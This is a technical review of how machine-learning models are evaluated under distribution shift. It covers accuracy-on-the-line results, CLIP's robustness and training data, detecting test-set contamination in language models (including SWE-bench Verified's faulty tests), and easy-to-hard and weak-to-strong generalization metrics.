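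Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that accuracy on Camelyon17's familiar hospitals and accuracy on its new hospital can move in opposite directions. They retrained the last layer of ten networks, which differed only in their random seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they added models trained to rely on different features from one another.

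This can happen when a feature is a good guide to the label in P but a misleading one in Q. If cows usually stand on grass in P and on sand in Q, a model that relies more on grass will do better on P and worse on Q.

Using standard training methods, Teney and colleagues also found that the shifted and unshifted scores moved in opposite directions, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets. On Waterbirds and a collection of research papers, the best point to stop training was clearly different for the two scores. This is a practical problem because developers often use the unshifted score to decide when to stop.

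**Noisy labels.** In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced the reversal deliberately. They trained more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW in which a photograph's region was linked to its label, and randomised half of the labels. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher unshifted accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. Without the label noise, the two accuracies rose together. They also rose together, though less closely, in networks that did not fit all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early.

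The proposed mechanism has three steps. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use "nuisance" features, which have nothing to do with the task. Each one does little harm on P. A shift that changes many of them at once can push the model's answer the wrong way. For a linear classifier that uses n nuisance features, Sanyal and colleagues prove that the shift changes a positive answer with a probability of at least

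1 − exp[−(nwu − c)² / (2ns²W²)]

Here n is the number of nuisance features, and their weights are between w and W in size. The average push against the classifier per unit of weight is u, the spread of the shift in each feature is s, and the largest score the classifier gives is c. The result holds only if nwu is larger than c. If w = W = s = 1, u = 0.5 and c = 10, the probability is at least 71% with 40 nuisance features and above 99.9% with 100. More training data can therefore make things worse, because a larger dataset has more wrong labels to memorise.

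Randomising half of the labels is extreme, and other researchers had deliberately built the link between region and label into this version of FMoW. The experiments show that the reversal can happen and that avoiding a perfect fit to noisy labels can prevent it, but they don't show how common the reversal is.

In the largest study, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks with nine architectures and tested them on 172 pairs of image datasets. They describe four typical patterns.

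| Pattern | Example, P then Q | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Clip art, then sketches | The unshifted score predicts the shifted one |
| Vertical line | Sketches, then photographs | Models equally good on P differ widely on Q |
| Horizontal line near zero | Infographics, then quick drawings | Nothing the models learned transfers |
| No clear trend | One wildlife camera, then another | The unshifted score is little help |

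The rising line appeared for only some of the pairs. Even so, the unshifted error rate predicted the shifted error rate better than any other measure taken on P, including calibration and accuracy on artificially damaged images. Accuracy on other shifted datasets predicted it even better.

Wenzel and colleagues never saw a falling line, which seems to contradict Teney and colleagues, probably because the two teams tested different models. Wenzel and colleagues used four combinations of learning rate and training length, chosen to include the best-performing models. Teney and colleagues reproduced the vertical line on Camelyon17 from their own results by keeping only models trained for ten passes and plotting all ten networks together. Their explanation is convincing for that dataset. But the ordinary models there differed little in unshifted accuracy, and the clearest falling lines came from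 models trained to be different, so falling lines may be less common among the models that developers consider using.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have found failures that a single scatter plot can hide. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, then searched each shifted test set for a subset on which models with higher unshifted accuracy did worse. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

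| Shifted test set | Examples in the subset | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, test hospital | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from a new collection | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita, a new wildlife camera | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 250 | 6% |

On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 over the subset. The subset had almost the same share of healthy patients as the full set but a larger share with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. A user could therefore pick the model with the best average and get worse results for many patients.

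A search for negative correlations will tend to find some. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used one group of models to choose each subset and another to measure the correlation. On the X-rays, the result also held when the two groups had different architectures. The most often misclassified examples gave correlations near zero, so the subsets are not just the hardest examples. Running the same search on held-out P data would be a useful further control, because better models may also do worse on some unshifted examples.

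Salaudeen and colleagues found a different pattern when they tested vision-language models without training them further on these datasets. Models that were more accurate on the unshifted data also tended to be more accurate on the subsets, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. They warn against interpreting this as robustness, because both sets may be unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

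A close fit may also be a sign that the benchmark is a poor test of some methods. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a shift exposes models that rely on misleading features, and show that the line then disappears. They conclude that most leading benchmarks are unsuitable for testing methods meant to remove such features. If so, a method that gains nothing on ImageNetV2 might still help on a shift that exposes reliance on those features.

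In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) tested whether more data still moves models along the line when datasets are very large. They trained models on eight real tasks, such as predicting flight delays and detecting bank fraud, using between 10,000 and about ten million rows. Shifted and unshifted performance mostly improved together on smaller training sets but could diverge beyond about a million rows. On several tasks, simple neural networks got better on unshifted data and worse on shifted data when the researchers used unshifted validation data to tune them and decide when to stop training. With shifted validation data, performance on the shifted test set generally held steady or improved. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, was less sensitive to the choice of validation data.

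Similarly, larger networks did better on unshifted data, especially with large training sets, but beyond a moderate size they brought little or no consistent gain on shifted data. These results limit how far we can generalize Miller and colleagues' finding about training-set size, since CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. They also give a stronger reason to tune on shifted data than the image experiments described earlier, at least for very large tables.

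*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines data pooled from several sources, where the link between source and label changes between training and testing. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy on unshifted data did not strongly predict worst-group accuracy on shifted data. The size and direction of the shift predicted it much better. Five runs are few, but the result is a reason not to assume that a line that holds for average accuracy also holds for worst-group accuracy.

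Effective robustness on one shifted test set may also be a poor predictor of effective robustness on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on one dataset and scored it on seven others at several points during training. For each test set, they fitted a curve predicting the shifted score from the unshifted one and kept the residuals, which are a form of effective robustness. The residuals on two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, with no overall pattern.

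Some of that inconsistency may be noise. One 30-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% on one shifted set but 49.7% on another, where chance accuracy is 50%, and residuals mean little when a model is only guessing. Boglioni and colleagues are still right to recommend several shifted test sets, because one residual is not enough to support a claim of general robustness.

### The choice of baseline models

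Effective robustness depends on which models count as ordinary. On the illustrative baseline, the model that scores 80% on the unshifted test set and 75% on the shifted one has an effective robustness of +4.2 points. If the baseline models had training data that made them more robust, the line might be logit(A_Q) = logit(A_P) − 0.2. The model's expected shifted accuracy would then be 76.6%, and its effective robustness would be −1.6 points.

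The two lines on iWildCam show that this can happen with real data, and language models provide further evidence. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another, where loss measures how badly the model predicts text. The pretraining data determined the trend, while model size, training settings and even large differences in architecture had little effect.

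The dependence is acceptable if the baseline suits the question. A study testing a training method should use baseline models with the same training data as the new model, while a study testing whether extra data help should use ordinary models trained without those data. Either study should name its baseline models and show the scatter around the line, as Taori and colleagues did by refitting it to 1,000 resampled sets of models. If the scatter is as wide as it is on Camelyon17, the line doesn't give a useful expected score, and comparing shifted scores directly is better.

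### Lines that bend

The baseline may not stay straight, especially beyond the accuracy of the models used to fit it. Suppose the baseline models lie on the illustrative curve and have unshifted scores between 60% and 80%. For a new model with an unshifted score of 95%, extending the logit line gives an expected shifted score of 92.0%, while extending a straight line through the raw percentages at 60% and 80% gives 88.2%. If the new model scores 92% on Q, its effective robustness would be zero by the logit line and 3.8 points by the raw-percentage line. That difference is larger than the gain models got from extra data on ImageNetV2 in 2020.

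The logit scale does not remove every bend. On ImageNet-A, the filter produces a sharp bend at ResNet-50's accuracy, and Taori and colleagues fitted a separate line on each side of it. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a moon-shaped relation between accuracies on different subpopulations when the training data contain a misleading correlation. Wrong labels could also flatten the line at high accuracies, because no model can be expected to match them.

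The best remedy is to compare models with similar unshifted scores, which needs no extrapolation. In *CNS-Bench*, for example, the VMamba architecture did better under shift than other networks with comparable ImageNet accuracy. Larger models also did better, but partly because they were already more accurate without the shifts. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Mitra and LimiX scored lower under shift than expected from their unshifted scores. With so few models, a plot of both scores is more informative than a fitted line.

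If a new model is more accurate than every baseline model, its developer can train weaker versions on less data and compare them with baseline models of equal accuracy. This assumes that any robustness advantage does not depend on the amount of training data, so a plot of the results should also include the full model's scores.

### Effectively robust but less accurate

The adversarially trained video models had positive effective robustness but lower shifted accuracy than ordinary ones. Taori and colleagues address this by requiring a useful method to have positive relative robustness as well. Navarro and colleagues similarly score a traffic predictor's "quality" against a naive baseline, separately from its stability, because a predictor that already performs poorly can degrade little under shift.

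Someone choosing a finished model should ignore effective robustness and use the shifted score. A less accurate model above the line can still interest a researcher, because later improvements might raise its accuracy without removing its advantage. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* makes this case for generative classifiers. But the advantage may not last. Teney and colleagues cite a finding by Andreassen and colleagues that pretrained models rise above the line early in fine-tuning but return to it by the end. Developers would therefore need to show that the advantage remains at the accuracy they intend to reach.

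## Choosing the unshifted set when training data are broad or unknown

For a classifier trained on ImageNet, the unshifted test set is the ImageNet validation set. A model trained on a large part of the web has no obvious unshifted test set, and its developer may not disclose the training data. It is also uncertain whether the shifted test set is shifted for that model, because the training data may include it or many examples like it.

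CLIP raised both problems for image classifiers. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web, each paired with its caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a duck", and picks the closest match. It can therefore classify ImageNet images without having trained on ImageNet, so it is unclear whether ImageNet is unshifted data for CLIP.

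### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

The original CLIP models' accuracy drops only 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, about half the drop of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions, the texts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each image with its own caption. They ruled out size because training on smaller sets had not changed effective robustness in earlier experiments.

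To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained a CLIP model on the images with these captions and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line on the shifted test sets, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

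Fang and colleagues then tried the reverse, keeping the varied images and dropping most of the language. They took a network that had learned only from the images in YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. They then trained it to recognise ImageNet classes, using the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

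The last two explanations also failed. Some wordings of the test-time texts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that a more diverse training distribution is the main cause. Their experiments are good evidence that the choice of training images matters, but weaker evidence that diversity is the reason. A web collection might help because it is varied, or because it contains many images like those in the shifted test sets. They also used ImageNet as the unshifted set throughout, although it was the training distribution for only some of the models.

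### Two unshifted sets that give opposite rankings

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed how much the choice of unshifted set matters. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. They also built an unshifted test set from YFCC by holding out images and labelling them automatically from their captions.

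On a plot of ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models, as in earlier work. On a plot of ImageNetV2 accuracy against YFCC accuracy, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models. Each group looked more robust when the unshifted set came from the other group's training data.

An invented example shows how this happens. The table gives accuracies for two models trained on ImageNet and two trained on captioned web images.

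| Model | ImageNet test | Web test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ImageNet model | 75.0 | 40.0 | 49.9 |
| Weak ImageNet model | 45.0 | 15.4 | 21.4 |
| Strong web model | 45.0 | 70.0 | 43.0 |
| Weak web model | 18.9 | 40.0 | 17.7 |

Of the two models that score 45% on ImageNet, the web model scores 21.6 points higher on the shifted test. Of the two that score 40% on the web test, the ImageNet model scores 32.2 points higher on the shifted test. Both comparisons pair a strong model on unfamiliar data with a weak model on familiar data.

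Shi and colleagues therefore predict the shifted score from both unshifted scores. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two unshifted sets, the expected shifted accuracy is

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

where expit reverses the logit, and w₁, w₂ and b come from a least-squares fit to many models. The rest of the calculation is the same as before, with a plane in place of the line. All four models in the example lie on the plane with w₁ = 0.6, w₂ = 0.4 and b = −0.5, so each has an effective robustness of zero.

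To fit the plane, they trained 103 models on ImageNet, on YFCC, and on mixtures of the two, with different amounts of data. They repeated this with 107 models for ImageNet and LAION, a larger collection of captioned web images. The table gives average effective robustness over four shifted sets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

| Comparison | Models | ImageNet as the only unshifted set | Both unshifted sets |
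|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | Trained on ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | Trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | Trained on ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | Trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The ImageNet models have negative values in the first column of numbers because the baseline was fitted to all the models, including the web-trained ones. The LAION models' advantage over the ImageNet models fell from 11.0 points to almost zero.

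Adding a second predictor always improves a least-squares fit, but rarely as much as in the LAION comparison on ImageNet-R, where R² rose from 0.22 to 0.98. The plane was also fairly accurate for models not used to fit it. LAION-trained CLIP models that Shi and colleagues downloaded had an average effective robustness of 22.6 points with ImageNet alone and 1.3 points with both sets. The 1.3-point average includes 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, partly offset by small negative values on two other sets.

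The same correction applies to small images. Models trained on ImageNet seemed more robust than CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.2, with an average effective robustness of 3.9 points. Using both the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets as the unshifted comparison reduced this to 0.6 points.

Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models do not have better effective robustness than standard classifiers. That is right under their definition, but training on web images may still help on the shifted sets. LAION contains drawings, so a test set held out from LAION may partly measure how well a model recognises drawings. Comparing only models with equal scores on it would then remove some of the advantage that LAION gives on ImageNet-Sketch. The result means that a CLIP model's shifted score is about what its scores on both training sources would predict.

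The method also requires knowing what every model was trained on, which rules out most commercial models. Shi and colleagues add that the two unshifted sets should be closer to each other than either is to the shifted set. They do not know how to define the training distribution of a model made by averaging the weights of several others.

### Removing the shifted images from the training data

A more direct way to test whether CLIP handles unfamiliar styles is to remove those styles from its training data. An earlier study had removed near-copies of test images from LAION and found that CLIP still did well, but other drawings and paintings remained and made up at least 6.4% of the filtered data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) set out to remove all images in these styles.

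They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches and paintings) or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on some of these images and set them so that about 98% of the images put in a category would belong there. They then used the classifiers to sort about 200 million LAION images, which gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed photographs from the rendition test sets and renditions from the photograph test sets.

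They then trained the same CLIP design on four sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

This is a mixed-to-test comparison with natural images as P and renditions as Q. The gap is 24.3 points with 16 million renditions. The training sets are the same size and accuracy on natural images hardly differs, so neither the amount of data nor a generally worse model can explain the gap. On most rendition sets, accuracy stayed at around 40% of that of a model trained on random LAION images, whether the training set had 4 million or 57 million images.

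Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training only makes models appear to generalize to new styles. Their evidence is strong for renditions, though the study used one network design and far fewer images than OpenAI did. A model that had seen almost no renditions still got 17.8% of them right, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer added renditions to reach a given score, so some of what the models learned from natural images carried over to renditions.

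The experiment also helps to interpret Fang and colleagues' result. The training distribution determines CLIP's robustness to renditions largely because it includes renditions. This may not be true of other shifts, since on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the models trained on natural images had about the same effective robustness as those trained on all of LAION.

A model's robustness to a particular shift can depend on which web data it was trained on, so knowing only that it was trained on "web data" is not enough. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 CLIP models on ImageNet photographs that other researchers had labelled for features such as unusual poses or backgrounds. Models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes than those trained on WIT, OpenAI's own collection, but less robust to unusual backgrounds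 and poses.

### Finding test items in a language model's training data

Developers train language models on text from much of the web, so the training data often include public tests. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for very large text collections, found several ways this happens. Some benchmarks take their questions from the web. Online quizzes and other benchmarks copy questions, and papers and blogs quote them as examples. Most of the exposed items the search found included both the question and the answer.

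Even slight exposure to a test set during training can affect a model's results on it. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments that deliberately added the MATH test, a set of mathematics problems, to training data. A single copy lowered the models' loss on the test below what they could have reached without it, even with unlimited training. The models had at most 344 million parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

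Outsiders usually can't search the training data, but they can look for signs of exposure in a model's answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first part of a problem, such as the first 60%, and checked how closely they reproduced the rest and whether they still gave the right answer. Another method hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three filled in the hidden option correctly much less often on newly written problems than on existing benchmarks. They still got some of the new ones right, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess does not always mean exposure.

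These methods show whether a model was probably trained on a test item, but not how many points this added to its score. Measuring the effect on the score requires a comparison with other items, and three kinds of comparison are common.

| Compared with the old test | What the model may find different | What can be mistaken for memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| New problems written to match it | Only that the problems are new | A difference in difficulty |
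| Altered versions of its problems | The wording, numbers or format | Real trouble with the alteration |
| Problems published after the training data ends | The problems and the period they come from | Changes in difficulty or topic over time |

New matched problems are meant to have no shift. Altered problems are deliberately shifted, so a drop in performance on them may come from memorised wording, the shift or both.

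### New problems to match old ones

GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created a private counterpart, GSM1k, with an approach modelled on ImageNetV2. People wrote every problem without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote new ones that took that number too. Other people solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check, and the team kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

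Accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. A score near 60% on 1,205 problems has a margin of error of almost 3 points, so drops across a model family are better evidence than a small drop in one model.

Matching a new test to the original on a rough measure of difficulty can leave the new test harder, as happened with ImageNetV2, and the number of steps is only a rough measure. Zhang and colleagues made three checks.

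- **Telling the sets apart.** People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The difference is within chance for 1,205 attempts.
- **Human solving speed.** Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems. From the published standard deviations, the difference has a margin of error of roughly 0.8 problems, so GSM1k could still be about a tenth slower to solve.
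- **Models that could not have seen GSM8K.** GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate it, did about equally well on both sets. Models this weak probably solve few problems in either set, which would leave little room for a difference.

The best evidence that GSM1k and GSM8k are equally difficult may be that the leading models scored about as well on both. If GSM1k were much harder, their accuracy should have dropped as other models' did, unless both sets were easy for them. Some Claude models even scored slightly higher on GSM1k.

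Memorisation seems to explain only part of the drops. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its developers' training method may have leaked information about how to solve the problems. Developers can also overfit a benchmark by collecting similar training problems, or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it. The Llemma models hardly dropped, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

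A model whose score does not drop on the new test may still have seen the old one. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral kept the old test out of only that model's training data. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems of this difficulty whether or not it has seen the old ones.

### Correcting for unequal difficulty

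If the new problems might be harder, a model known not to have seen either set can show by how much. The estimate of the gain from exposure is

(old score − new score) for the suspect model − (old score − new score) for the clean model

*CoEval* (2026) describes a method for generating new test items. As a demonstration, it trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions, then tested it on those and on 100 new ones.

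| Model | Old questions | New questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B before memorising | 62.5 | 53.0 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B after memorising | 100.0 | 74.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 81.0 | 3.5 |

The new questions were evidently harder, since the small model did 9.5 points worse on them before it had memorised anything. Subtracting this from 26.0 leaves about 16 points due to memorisation. With GPT-4o mini as the clean model, the estimate would be 22.5 points, because a stronger model's score drops less when questions get harder. The clean model should therefore be as similar as possible to the suspect one. An earlier version of the same model is ideal, but outsiders rarely have one. With only 100 new questions, these estimates are uncertain by several points.

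The same calculation works for tests split by date. Suppose a model's training data end in December 2025, and it scores 80% on competition problems from 2025 and 65% on problems from 2026. An older model, whose data end in 2024, scores 60% and 52% on the same two sets. Neither set was in the older model's training data, so its 8-point drop suggests that the 2026 problems are harder. If the added difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, exposure would account for the other 7 points of the newer model's 15-point drop. If it lowers the logits of both scores equally instead, the estimate for exposure is 9 points.

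The publication date is only a rough guide to exposure. A problem from 2026 may be a copy of an older one, and a developer may update a model with later data. Topics also change, so a programming test from 2026 may use software that did not exist when the training data ended. That would be a real shift, and it might lower an older model's score more than a newer one's, which would make the estimate of exposure too small.

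### Altered problems

Changing a problem slightly can remove the benefit of having memorised it. *Hubble* (2025) trained a set of language models for studying memorisation and deliberately put test items into the training data. One of the tests was WinoGrande, in which changing a word or two in a sentence changes the answer. The models did not generalise from the inserted sentences to the changed versions.

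*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked for this effect in six existing models using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Accuracy fell when the researchers reworded the questions, and it fell most in the subjects whose questions were most exposed online. That pattern is better evidence of memorisation than the drop alone, because rewording can also make a question less clear. A web search found far fewer exposed questions than tests of the models' behaviour did, with a difference of about 38 percentage points for science and technology subjects.

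A good control is to make the same alterations to problems the model has not seen. If rewording lowers a model's score by 6 points on an old test and 2 points on a new one, about 4 of the 6 points probably come from familiarity with the old wording. The other 2 are the effect of the rewording itself, which is relevant to a study of robustness.

A program can easily make as many variants of an old problem as needed by changing its numbers. But Zhang and colleagues point out that these variants cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. A model that has memorised the method for one problem would still do well on every variant of it.

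### Exposure and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was a standard benchmark for programming ability until early 2026. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a description of a real bug in a public software project. The model writes a fix, and the task counts as solved if the fix passes hidden tests. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

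Faulty tests were part of the reason. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for extra features. OpenAI chose these tasks because they were hard, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the faulty tasks number about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

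The other reason was that models had been exposed to the tasks in training. OpenAI used one model to question three others, including models from Anthropic and Google, about each task. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. This exposure also helped models pass the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from a later version of the software.

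Faulty tests lower the scores of models that write good fixes. Exposure to the tasks during training raises scores, especially on tasks that a model could not otherwise pass. A rise from 75% to 81% could therefore come from better programming or from better recall of what the tests require. Correcting the tests would remove some of the advantage of exposure, because a model would no longer need to know details that the task descriptions omit.

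Passing the tests does not guarantee a good fix, either. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, paid four of the projects' maintainers to review fixes that had passed. The maintainers would not have accepted many of them. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark.

OpenAI first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of these tasks are broken, and withdrew the recommendation. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so by this estimate the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have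 tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes.

A lower score on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified would be poor evidence of memorisation, because SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are longer and nobody matched the two sets for difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k. A fair comparison would need new tasks from similar projects, with the same people checking the tests in both sets.

### Fine-tuning and the share of the gap recovered

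Only a few companies can retrain a large language model from scratch on chosen data. But many uses adapt an existing model, for example by fine-tuning it on a few hundred examples or putting ten examples in its prompt. A researcher can then compare the model adapted with examples from P to the same model adapted with examples from Q. The original training data may be unknown, but they are the same in both cases.

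In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) did this with easy questions as P and hard ones as Q. The comparison matters for alignment because people may be unable to supply correct answers for the hardest tasks they want a model to do. If training on easy tasks works nearly as well, they may not need those answers.

Each comparison uses three scores, all on hard questions: the model with easy examples, with hard examples and with none. The *supervision gap recovered* is

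SGR = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

It is 100% if easy examples help as much as hard ones, and 0% if they do not help at all. The shift cost is the score with hard examples minus the score with easy ones, so

SGR = 1 − shift cost / (hard − none)

The same shift cost can therefore give very different shares, as in this invented example.

| Task | No examples | Easy examples | Hard examples | Shift cost | Share recovered |
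|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 58 | 60 | 2 | 90% |
| Second | 56 | 58 | 60 | 2 | 50% |

On the second task, even hard examples gain only 4 points, so small errors in the score change the share a lot. The share would be 33% if the score with hard examples were 62 instead of 60, and 100% if it were 58.

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions and several definitions of difficulty, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. The table gives results for Llama-2-70B on hard questions, with eight or ten examples in the prompt.

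| Questions | Difficulty measured by | Share recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | Grade level | 96% | 86 to 106% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | High school or college | 97% | 38 to 156% |
| StrategyQA, general knowledge | Reasoning steps | 72% | −21 to 165% |
| GSM8K, arithmetic | Reasoning steps | 79% | 19 to 139% |

Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples usually recover 70 to 100% of the gap. The ARC result supports this conclusion well, but the other results are too uncertain to support it individually. For StrategyQA, the data are consistent both with easy examples being useless and with their being better than hard ones. The intervals were much narrower when the researchers tested on questions of all difficulties, but that is an easier test of the claim.

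Training on easy examples can be better than training on hard ones when the hard ones cost more or have more labelling errors. In one experiment with MMLU questions, training on easy examples with 10% of the labels wrong gave better results on hard questions than training on hard examples with 20% wrong. If labels for Q are unreliable, a reference model trained on Q may not achieve the best possible performance on Q.

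Exposure is still a problem because Hase and colleagues could not check whether the models had seen the test questions. A model that had memorised the answers to hard questions might start giving those answers after only a few examples of any kind. They recommend repeating the experiment on questions that are private or that date from after the training data ends.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reached a less optimistic conclusion about large differences in difficulty. It divided the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels based on how well language models answered them, rather than on human judgement. Performance fell significantly as the training and test levels moved apart, in both directions. Hase and colleagues had also found that the share for college questions fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade ones. The two studies are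 compatible if easy examples work well only when they are not too easy. They may also disagree partly because they define difficulty differently, since Hase and colleagues found that different measures of difficulty agreed poorly about which questions were hard.

Changing how a task is represented can matter more than changing its difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), most ways of training a model on easier planning tasks improved its results on harder ones, but training on tasks in one representation brought almost no gain, or even a loss, on equivalent tasks in another.

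Alignment researchers use a similar comparison to study *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers. The weaker model stands in for people who supervise an AI system more capable than they are. Burns and colleagues, who introduced the problem in 2023, used the weak model's score as the starting point rather than the strong model's untrained score. That can make the share of the gap recovered look much larger. Suppose the weak model scores 40%, and the strong model scores 55% untrained, 58% after learning from the weak model and 60% after learning from correct answers. The strong model has recovered 90% of the gap measured from the weak model's score, but only 60% of the gap measured from its own untrained score.

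*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) tests whether small models can teach larger ones to follow human preferences. The student model improved more when its teacher was close to it in size, such as when both had 7 billion parameters, than when a 1.5-billion-parameter model taught a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger improvement may not be a larger share of the possible improvement, which may also differ between pairs. For tasks where people can still provide reliable judgements, training the same student on those judgements would show how much improvement was possible.
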